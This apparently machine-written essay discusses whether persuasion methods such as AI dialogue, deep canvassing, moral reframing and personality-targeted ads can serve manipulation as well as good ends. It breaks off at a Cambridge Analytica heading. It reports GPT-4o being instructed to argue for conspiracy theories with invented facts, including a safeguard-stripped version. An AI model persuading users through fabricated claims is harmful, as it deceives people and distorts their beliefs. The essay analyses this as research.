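# Dual Use in Persuasion Research: Can Methods That Persuade for Good Ends Be Turned to Manipulation?

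## Persuasion, manipulation and dual use

Persuasion research is the study of how communication changes what people believe and do. Psychologists and political scientists have used it to reduce prejudice and to raise money for charity, and much of the recent work uses chatbots. Methods that change minds for a good purpose may also work for a bad one.

Two studies of conspiracy theories illustrate the problem. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had believers discuss their theory with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person, and belief fell by about 20%. The corrected data of September 2026, covering 2,044 people, leave that figure unchanged. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested the method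 in both directions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers told GPT-4o to argue either against it ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). One participant in the bunking group half suspected that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemical trails from aircraft, to control behaviour. This person's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after a second one in which GPT-4o refuted the false claims.

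Persuasion, in the neutral sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It covers both a doctor's advice and a swindler's sales pitch. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define it similarly, as altering another's beliefs. They don't require intent when the persuader is an AI system, because a system can change minds without its designers wanting it to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate, and call the wider category "influence". They think the broad usage makes it puzzling how a good thing (persuasion) becomes a bad thing (manipulation), but this puzzle doesn't arise if "persuasion" is a neutral term.

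Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving reasons they can assess. Philosophers disagree about whether deception, pressure or bypassed judgement is its defining feature.

### What makes influence manipulative

The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys the field in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He first considers the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a pure case if it worked the way people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making the viewer buy a Coke. Few real tactics are like that. A person being guilt-tripped still deliberates, but badly, so a strict reading of "bypass" leaves out most of what people call manipulation. A loose reading, on which any non-rational influence counts, includes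 too much. Dressing up for a job interview would count, since it tells the employer almost nothing about what the candidate is like day to day, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that produces faulty beliefs or emotions. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, as well as suspicions and a rage that the facts do not warrant. Invented evidence about chemtrails is also a clear case of trickery. The account fits peer pressure and emotional blackmail poorly, because the target may see the whole situation accurately and still give in.

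Pressure accounts of manipulation start from cases where one person influences another without either persuading them by argument or forcing them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best option but takes it for the sake of the relationship. Iago manipulates Othello without this kind of pressure, however, and most philosophers who hold pressure accounts claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, not that all manipulation involves it.

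Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and agrees that an evening of drinking is a bad idea, but plans one anyway. Friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where this person is likely to see them, and the person decides not to drink. The articles may be accurate, and the decision is better by the drinker's own standards. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends covertly steered the decision. But their account leaves out the many cases of manipulation that happen in the open, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone without hiding the method or the goal.

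Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases than either idea alone, but as Noggle acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry, it leaves unexplained what the two have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, which in the case of pressure is a choice against one's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees. One can assess a particular method of persuasion without settling this dispute. Anne Barnhill recommends naming the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is objectionable. One can ask this separately about deception, pressure and concealment.

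El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in AI-generated text in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, which can occur even when the process is sound. For example, someone might use honest argument to persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to.

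El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. The chatbot experiments show the same difficulty within a single method. GPT-4o persuades rationally when it lists accurate facts and manipulates when it invents facts, but the user sees the same confident, well-organised text in both cases.

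### Manipulating people for their own good

If manipulation works, a researcher with a good cause may be tempted to use it. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. The standard test case is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who could manipulate her into saying where. It is hard to maintain that he should refrain, so the debate is mostly about whether any moral objection remains if he goes ahead. On one view, he still does something wrong, but the lives saved outweigh it (philosophers call this a *pro tanto* wrong), and he should use an honest method if he has one. On another view, the presumption against manipulation no longer applies in such a case, and he has no moral reason to look for an honest method.

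Most well-meant manipulation is attractive because it benefits the target, a feature missing from the bomb case. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, feels tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. The friend has helped her carry out her own decision, so it is not obvious that he has undermined her autonomy. Massimo Renzo argues that the friend has still wronged her because, although he has made her happiness his goal, he has not treated her as an agent free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

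Cohen, by contrast, denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many small acts that ease social life, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go well. Sarah Buss makes a related point about courtship, which she thinks often involves manipulation and is frequently no worse for it. This disagreement is partly about how widely to use the word "manipulation". The examples are also small and personal, so they only weakly support something like deceiving thousands of voters for their own good.

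The condition about honest alternatives is the most relevant to persuasion research. If manipulation is acceptable only when no less wrongful means would work, its defenders have to show that honest persuasion fails. The 2024 experiments are evidence that honest persuasion often works against conspiracy theories, where many people had assumed it fails.

### Dual use, uplift and symmetry

Knowledge or a tool made for a good purpose has dual use if it can also serve a harmful one. Costello and colleagues, in the 2026 study, describe persuasive capacity as "fundamentally dual-use". Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, apply the same label to AI persuasion and add that its impact depends on how people design, deploy and govern the systems. The label is so broad that it also covers arithmetic, so it settles little by itself. Uplift, which is how much more a bad actor can achieve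 with a published finding than without it, is more useful for deciding what to publish. Uplift is different from effectiveness. A swindler who has told his victims to "act today" for twenty years gains nothing from a journal article on urgency, however large the effect it reports, but he could gain more from a weaker trick that had never occurred to him.

Some methods may also help one side more than the other. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced terms for this idea in a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He called violence a "symmetric weapon" because a punch lands equally hard whoever throws it, and he put documentaries in the same category. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to tobacco-funded research. Alexander expects both films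 to convince if the film-makers are equally good, whatever the facts are. His example of an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right, is logical debate. This requires everyone involved to be charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allows that such conditions may never occur. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he discussed the concern that an asymmetry can also favour the wrong side.

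Alexander's "good guys" have the truth and also mean well, but it helps to distinguish the two. A symmetric method persuades equally well for true and false claims, or for good and bad aims. A method can work better for true claims and still work equally well for good and bad aims. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at debunking them. But the instruction would not hinder anyone who argues accurately for a harmful purpose.

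A persuader can therefore turn a good method in three ways. The simplest is to attach it to a false claim, as in the chemtrails conversation. A persuader can also use true claims for a harmful aim. Alexander repeats the journalist Tim Harford's example of tobacco companies, which sponsored accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. Finally, the persuader can work covertly. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot that plays a romantic partner. When its user asks what to have for dinner, it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. The restaurant may be excellent, but the user does not know that the suggestion is an advertisement. One campaign can combine all three methods, and each calls for a different defence. Fact-checkers can catch the chemtrails claims but would find no errors in the sponsored research. A rule requiring disclosure would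 address the restaurant's hidden payment but would not stop someone from openly asserting a falsehood.

Uplift also depends on what a researcher releases. A working tool should normally give more uplift than a detailed procedure, and a procedure more than a general finding. A propagandist who reads that tailored evidence weakens conspiracy beliefs learns little more than that tailoring is worth trying. A procedure that includes the wording of the instructions and the number of rounds of conversation spares him the trial and error, and a working tool also removes the need for skill.

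That ordering does not hold when the tool is already on sale. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from which extra training had removed nearly all the safeguards, and it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points, and the difference between the two is small enough to be chance. Withholding the altered model would have done very little to hinder a propagandist who could give the ordinary one the same instructions. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, so how much any one publication helps a propagandist also depends on the products available.

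### How researchers measure persuasion

Claims about uplift and symmetry are about the size of effects, which researchers report in several units that are easy to confuse. In the first of the 2026 experiments, people in the debunking group rated their confidence in the conspiracy theory from 0 to 100. Their average rating was about 55 beforehand and fell by 12.1 points, which can also be reported as a 22% fall.

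Researchers also divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, to compare studies that used different scales. The debunking effect is 1.06 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But these participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so their starting answers were close together, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same 12-point change would be about half a standard deviation.

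Studies usually measure effects on yes-or-no actions, such as voting or donating, in percentage points. If 44% of people who heard an appeal give to a charity, compared with 40% of people who didn't hear it, the effect is 4 percentage points. It is also a 10% increase in the number of donors, which sounds more impressive. Political studies often also use "percentage points" for movement on a 0–100 scale of agreement, where a gain of 4 points need not mean that anybody changed sides.

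The 40% in that example comes from a control group, people who did not receive the persuasion and whose answers show what would have happened without it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had their control group talk with the AI about an unrelated subject. The 2026 experiments had no control group. Because control participants in earlier work with the same method had hardly changed their beliefs, the researchers treated the whole difference between before and after as the effect.

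The test for symmetry compared how far bunking and debunking moved belief. In the first experiment, bunking moved it 1.5 points further, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1 point less to 4 points more. This does not prove that the two effects are equal, but it makes it unlikely that debunking had an average advantage of much more than a point, in conversations that moved people by 12 to 14 points.

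## Deep canvassing: a method for reducing prejudice

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgemental conversation in which a canvasser and a voter exchange personal stories. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after California voters passed Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. David Fleischer, who directed the Center's Leadership LAB, believed he had found a way to begin changing prejudices that most people think are fixed, according to WCBU's *Study Finds Deep Conversations Can Reduce Transgender Prejudice* (2016). Few persuasion methods have been tested in so many field experiments, and the researchers have published their scripts.

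### A fraudulent study in *Science*

In December 2014, *Science* published a study that appeared to prove that the Center's conversations worked. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia, reported that a single conversation of about 20 minutes could win over opponents of same-sex marriage, and that gay canvassers did this better than straight ones. Slate's headline was "Cure Homophobia With This One Weird Trick!", according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025).

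David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, admired the study and were planning a similar one in Miami. Broockman said in an interview (Chipman, *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes*, 2016) that they examined LaCour's data and procedures unusually carefully because they wanted to use the same method. The dataset supposedly tracked 11,948 voters over several weeks. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) downloaded it on 15 May 2015 and wrote a report on its statistical irregularities, of which PBS counted eight.

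*Science* retracted the paper thirteen days after that download. According to the retraction notice (Science, 2015), LaCour had not produced the original survey data and did not agree to the retraction. PBS reported that he denied the accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed.

By then gay rights advocates in other countries were already using the paper as a template. Broockman and Kalla cite the Yes campaign in Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage, held five months after the paper was published. So campaigners read persuasion research and act on it faster than other scientists can check it.

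### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own study. In December 2014 Miami-Dade County had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. The Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, feared a backlash and sent out 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, invited 68,378 registered voters by post to an online survey, and 1,825 completed it. They randomly assigned these people to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. People who open the door to a stranger may differ from people who don't, and the placebo allowed the researchers to compare only people who had opened the door. Across both groups, 501 people did so. The researchers invited them to further surveys after three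 days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and included dozens of unrelated questions so that nobody would connect the surveys with the canvassers.

The conversation about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. The canvasser knocked unannounced, checked the voter's name and introduced themselves as a volunteer from SAVE. The canvasser then mentioned that voters might have to decide whether to repeal the new law, asked for the voter's view and the reasons for it, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. At this point canvassers explained what "transgender" means, and those who were transgender said so. The canvasser then asked about a time when other people had judged the voter negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to see in that memory something of what transgender people go through. The researchers thought this part was the most important. Finally,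 the canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

Deep canvassing raised people's ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect of canvassing lasted at least three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers both succeeded, which contradicts LaCour's claim that the canvasser's identity was decisive.

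The evidence about the law is weaker. In the first two surveys the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so from the sixth week they put a definition in the question, after registering this reasoning publicly. People who had discussed transgender issues were then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers next showed everyone one of three real attack ads that used hostile stereotypes of transgender people. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. At three months support had returned to its level before the ads and the gap was 0.30, which suggests that the effect of the conversations outlasted that of the ads. However, the tests of the last two gaps were one-tailed, a lenient standard, and the follow-up surveys had only about 400 respondents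 each.

### Which parts of the conversation do the work

The Miami conversation combined a video, a definition, some argument and an exchange of stories, so its success could have come from any of them. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested which parts mattered in three experiments with 6,869 voters.

The first experiment was about unauthorised immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Some voters had the full conversation, in which canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew and asked about "a time when someone showed [them] compassion when [they] really needed it". Others had a shortened version with the same arguments and corrections of misconceptions but no stories. The full conversation reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys that ran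 until about four and a half months later. The shortened version had no detectable effect. People who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies on the survey, compared with 29% in the placebo group.

The full conversations also lasted longer, 11 minutes against 5, so the extra time might explain the difference. The second experiment makes this less likely. In four cities, canvassers talked with voters about transgender people. Some only showed and discussed a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom and other customers intervened. These canvassers told no stories of their own and asked for none. Their conversations were about three minutes shorter than ones that also included the participants' own stories, but both versions had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. In the third experiment,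 canvassers exchanged stories by telephone, and the effect was 0.04 standard deviations.

On the same measure, the Miami effect was 0.16. Kalla and Broockman think the later effects were smaller mainly because the partner organisations, unlike the highly experienced Miami team, were new to such conversations. They admit that many psychologists would call effects of this size small, and that a campaign would need very many conversations to shift public opinion measurably.

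*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports later experiments that tested several kinds of storytelling separately. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question, known as "perspective-getting", was enough to reduce prejudice. Asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own as well, which had been thought central to the Miami conversation, added nothing.

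Listening also mattered less than canvassers believed. In *Listen for a change*, professional canvassers had ten-minute video calls about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the issue, but it did not make the story more persuasive. The story's effect was still present five weeks later, with or without good listening.

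This weakens the hope that deep canvassing is safe by design. If the method worked through the voter's own reflection or the canvasser's patience, it might favour people who are willing to hear the other side out. But telling a well-chosen story about a member of a group doesn't require that willingness, and people have told such stories for hostile purposes for centuries.

### Other issues, elections and chatbots

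Deep canvassing does not work on every subject. In 2015 volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center tried it on abortion and asked voters about mistakes they had made in their own relationships. Broockman and Kalla found no effect, and Broockman told Chipman this result was a reason not to see the method as a "silver bullet". Stories about relationships may have been too distant from abortion, and attitudes to abortion may also be harder to change.

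Results on policing and jails were mixed. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (2025), conversations increased support for jailing fewer people, whether or not canvassers explicitly discussed racism. The gains were clear after one week but limited at six months. They were also limited after people saw a counter-message, whereas the Miami effect held up better against opposition.

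The boldest claims for deep canvassing concern elections. In 2020 the progressive organisation People's Action held nearly 700 deep canvassing conversations in six battleground states and reported that every 100 conversations added 3.1 votes to Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump. Broockman and Kalla evaluated the programme, but the published account comes from People's Action. Kalla and Broockman's earlier paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

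That amounts to about 22 votes for the whole experiment, a small basis for a claim about presidential elections. People's Action also described the method as an estimated 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion programme. If the average programme has an effect of about zero, almost any positive effect will be many times larger. The organisation also claimed that the effect exceeds the 2016 margin of victory in nine states, but this would be true only if canvassers could speak to practically everyone.

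The Deep Canvass Institute, which People's Action helped to found, tried the method on a factual belief in 2022, with Broockman and Kalla again involved. Common Dreams reported that conversations about voting by mail produced a 4.2-percentage-point increase, after ten days, in agreement that all Americans should be allowed to do it. Belief that mail voting contributes to fraud fell by only 1.9 points. Telling stories may be better at changing what people want than what they think is true, though one experiment is weak evidence.

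Labour is the main cost of deep canvassing, and chatbots could remove it. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a social media chatbot that detected what a person was talking about and sent prewritten information and stories about transgender people. The statistically adjusted results showed an improvement in attitudes. However, people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and when the researchers allowed for the largest bias this could have caused, the range of possible effects included zero.

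A language model that writes its own replies has done better. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation immediately reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, the reduction was about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the person's experience with immigrants, the person said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change.

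The human canvassers' conversations about immigration had an effect of the same size, 0.12, among people who took part in them. Because that figure is an average over several months, the AI probably does somewhat worse per conversation, but it can hold far more of them. Deep canvassing may not be the best way for a chatbot to persuade people, however, since language models told to use it or moral reframing have been less persuasive than models given a basic prompt.

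### Use against minorities

All the campaigns in these experiments wanted to help the people they talked about. None of the experiments tested whether personal stories could make voters more hostile to a minority, and none of the published accounts describes a campaign that used deep canvassing to restrict minority rights. Common Dreams names only progressive groups and politicians as users of the method. Organisations trained by the Deep Canvass Institute have held more than 245,000 conversations.

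This lack of published cases is weak evidence that the method favours inclusion. Progressive organisations invented deep canvassing and supply researchers with canvassers and scripts, so the experiments were likely to test progressive causes. A researcher who wanted to increase prejudice against immigrants in a field experiment would also have trouble getting permission, and a campaign that used the method quietly would have no reason to publish its results. The lack of published cases does suggest that restrictive campaigns have not adopted deep canvassing openly on a large scale, despite ten years of favourable headlines.

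Nothing in the theory rules out using deep canvassing to increase prejudice. Kalla and Broockman describe their argument as "agnostic" about the content of the stories, and they list as an open question what would happen if both sides used the method. They think the effects on policy might cancel out, while voters might still become more tolerant of people who disagree with them. A canvasser opposed to immigration could describe a neighbour who was the victim of a crime by an immigrant, ask about a time when the voter felt unsafe, and listen without judging.

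The attack ads in the Miami experiment come closest to a field test of hostile persuasion. They lowered support for the law immediately, but the effect had disappeared by the three-month survey, while the effect of the friendly conversations lasted. The format may explain this difference, since the friendly message was a ten-minute conversation, the hostile one was a short video, and the effects of political advertising usually fade quickly whatever the message. Testing whether tolerant messages have more lasting effects than hostile ones would require delivering both in conversation.

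In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries*, Jeboda and Dovidio (2026) tried something similar with a chatbot, having 658 non-Latine White Americans talk with GPT-4o about Latine immigrants. The chatbot's messages stressed a shared American identity in one group, described immigrants as both Latine and American in another, and emphasised distinct cultural boundaries in a third. Participants who picked up the language of separateness were less willing to act on immigrants' behalf, and those who picked up the language of shared identity were more willing. This is only a correlation, and people who already felt distant from immigrants may have adopted the language of separateness more readily. Unlike in deep canvassing, the chatbot's messages focused on group identity and did not include personal stories.

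The most reasonable guess is that deep canvassing works equally well for opposing aims, if the persuader has a good story. How much a restrictive campaign would gain from the research is a separate question. Kalla and Broockman published their full scripts and data, and the Deep Canvass Institute has offered free online training. The scripts contain details that took work to discover, since canvassers in the immigration study spent about six weeks trying out prompts. They found, for example, that asking voters about a time they had received compassion worked better than asking about a time they had shown it.

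But that detail is specific to the cause, so opponents of immigration would have to repeat the work with their own stories. They would also need dozens of volunteers who can stay friendly while a stranger disagrees with them. They would already know the general lesson, that a vivid story about one person persuades better than a list of arguments. In the 1970s Anita Bryant's "Save Our Children" campaign in Miami portrayed gay people as a danger to children. In 2015 opponents of Houston's anti-discrimination law portrayed transgender women as men who assault girls in restrooms, and the city's voters rejected the law.

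### Moral reframing

The evidence of symmetry is more direct for moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the technique in experiments during the 2010s. A supporter of same-sex marriage might appeal to family values and national cohesion when speaking to conservatives. A supporter of high military spending might describe the armed forces to liberals as a route to social equality. Experiments on causes of both the left and the right have mostly found that reframing helps persuade.

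It can be hard to know which values a person holds, and an appeal to the wrong one can backfire. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them, talked with 1,034 voters in northern New England. They tried to work out each voter's moral values by listening, then adapted their case for abortion rights to those values. Voters became much more interested in taking action, and there was some evidence that their views on policy changed. The earlier abortion conversations in Los Angeles had no effect, so listening may be more useful for choosing an argument than for making someone receptive to one.

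Software can also choose which arguments to use with each person. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice*, gave people a questionnaire about their moral values and had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights in matching terms, emphasizing fairness to one person and respect for authority to another. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations on various measures, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later. No group received a generic argument, so the matching itself may have contributed little. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group, though the results held after several statistical corrections for this.

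A persuader can use moral reframing without saying anything false. The military has been a route out of poverty for some people, and a lobbyist for an arms manufacturer can accurately say so. Fact-checking would therefore do nothing to prevent misuse of the technique. Its main moral weakness is insincerity, because the speaker may not care about the value he or she invokes.

### Listening in order to persuade

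A similar worry applies to deep canvassing itself, because the canvasser seems to take an interest in the voter's life but is there to change the voter's mind. The researchers' own explanation of why the method works supports a serious objection, which is that it looks a lot like manipulation because it gets past people's defences against being manipulated. Kalla and Broockman write that people resist arguments partly because they fear manipulation, and that stories seem less manipulative and provoke fewer counter-arguments. Listeners become absorbed in them and enter "a less critical state of mind". The canvassers in the immigration study also hoped that voters would end up stating aloud, as their own conclusion, something contrary to their original view.

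Defenders can reply that canvassers hide very little. They say which organisation they come from and which issue they want to discuss, and they explain their own position before they leave. In Miami they also showed voters the opposing arguments and asked them directly whether the conversation had changed their minds. Anyone could close the door, and about 30% of those whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation did not finish it. The conversations can also influence the canvassers. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, using data on three campaigns, that activists can become less hostile to their opponents by hearing voters' perspectives. The researchers arguably concealed more than the canvassers did, because they presented their surveys as unrelated to the visits.

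Listening is also the less troubling part of the method, since it doesn't seem to be what persuades people. It is harder to say whether a story gives people a reason they can assess. Someone who has never met a transgender person learns something relevant to an anti-discrimination law from hearing what happened to one in a restaurant. But a voter can't learn what is typical from one true story, and a canvasser who picks the most moving case may leave a false impression of the whole group, as may an opponent who picks the most frightening one. The defence of deep canvassing therefore depends on its stories being true and reasonably representative. Human canvassers mostly meet the first condition by talking about themselves and people they know. A chatbot has no personal acquaintances to describe, and it can invent a moving story for either side in seconds.

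## Psychological targeting and Cambridge Analytica

Psychological targeting means matching a message to the recipient's personality or other psychological traits. It is closely related to moral reframing, but a canvasser has to work out a voter's values in conversation, whereas an advertiser can infer traits from online behavior. The technique became notorious in 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users to profile American voters. The company did buy the data, but Britain's data protection regulator found nothing new in its methods. There is no good evidence that they changed many votes, though many people concluded that the company had used academic psychology to swing elections.

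### Predicting personality from Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality. The volunteers took psychological tests and shared their Facebook Likes (the pages, products and musicians they had endorsed). The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They then used singular-value decomposition, a standard way of compressing large tables, to replace those columns with 100 components that summarised which Likes tend to occur together. They used ordinary regression to estimate each trait from the components, and checked the estimates on people whose data they had held back.

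Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For one gay and one straight man, it did so 88% of the time. Picking gay men out of a whole population is much harder because only about 4% of the men in the sample were gay, so a list of the men the model rated most likely to be gay would still contain many straight men. Most of the useful clues were indirect. Fewer than 5% of gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking "Curly Fries".

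Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists commonly describe it with the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores predicted from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three. Even a correlation of 0.43 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation between people unexplained. Kosinski and colleagues argued that Likes were about as informative about openness as their questionnaire, because people who took it twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. But their 20-item questionnaire was unusually unstable. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used a 30-item one and found a correlation of 0.85 when people retook it months later. Later predictions from online traces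 have been about as accurate as the 2013 ones. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024), found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. Such predictions are too rough to describe an individual reliably, but an advertiser can still use them to reach an audience that is more extraverted than average.

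Kosinski and colleagues expected their method to improve product recommendations and to make psychological measurement cheaper and harder to cheat. They also listed as a benefit insurance advertising that emphasizes security to neurotic people and potential threats to emotionally stable ones, though this could equally be listed as a danger. They warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could infer people's sexuality or politics without consent, and that such a prediction might threaten someone's freedom or life even if it was wrong.

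### Matching advertisements to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether targeting people by personality helps persuade them, using three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes but not by personality. The researchers therefore searched the myPersonality data for Likes typical of people at one end of a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts, and entered them in Facebook's advertising tool. They needed only one Like per person and never saw any individual's data.

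The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both sets to both groups. Matching an ad to a woman's personality had no effect on clicks, but women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one. Purchases were rare, with 238 among 1.58 million women in the matching groups and 152 among 1.55 million in the others, a difference of about 53 purchases per million people reached.

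The second campaign advertised a crossword app, with ads matched to people's openness. People who saw a matching ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install, but the gain in installations came mainly from people low in openness. The third campaign was for a bubble-shooting game whose usual audience turned out to be introverted. The company's standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action. The researchers' version read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" and produced about 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. This comparison is the most useful for a real advertiser, who would otherwise show everyone the same ad. The first two campaigns compared matching ads with ads written for the opposite personality, which makes the benefit of matching look larger.

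Matz and colleagues discussed good and bad uses of psychological targeting. An advertiser could direct people who show early signs of depression to professional advice, or could show casino advertisements to people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. They also mentioned press reports that one of the 2016 presidential campaigns had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, and noted that these reports might not be true. They thought privacy law was badly prepared for a technique that collects no individual data. A Columbia Business School article on the research called for a public debate about when to allow such targeting and how to regulate it.

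The main methodological criticism, made by Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson in 2018, is that the experiments did not randomly assign people to ads. An advertiser specifies an audience, but Facebook's software chooses who in that audience sees each ad, favouring people who are likely to respond. The women who saw matching ads may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the wording. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

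The design of the first two campaigns gives the reply some support. If the software had found keener shoppers for one of the ads, that ad would have done better with both audiences, which would not look like an effect of matching. But the software could have selected people differently for each combination of ad and audience, and the published data can't rule this out. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where the ad for open-minded people reached 29,277 of them and only 8,926 of the less open-minded, though unequal spending might also explain that. The third campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new ad may have done better partly because it would appeal more to anyone. The experiments make it plausible that matching increases sales a little, but they don't establish by how much, and none of them involved politics.

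### What Cambridge Analytica bought and sold

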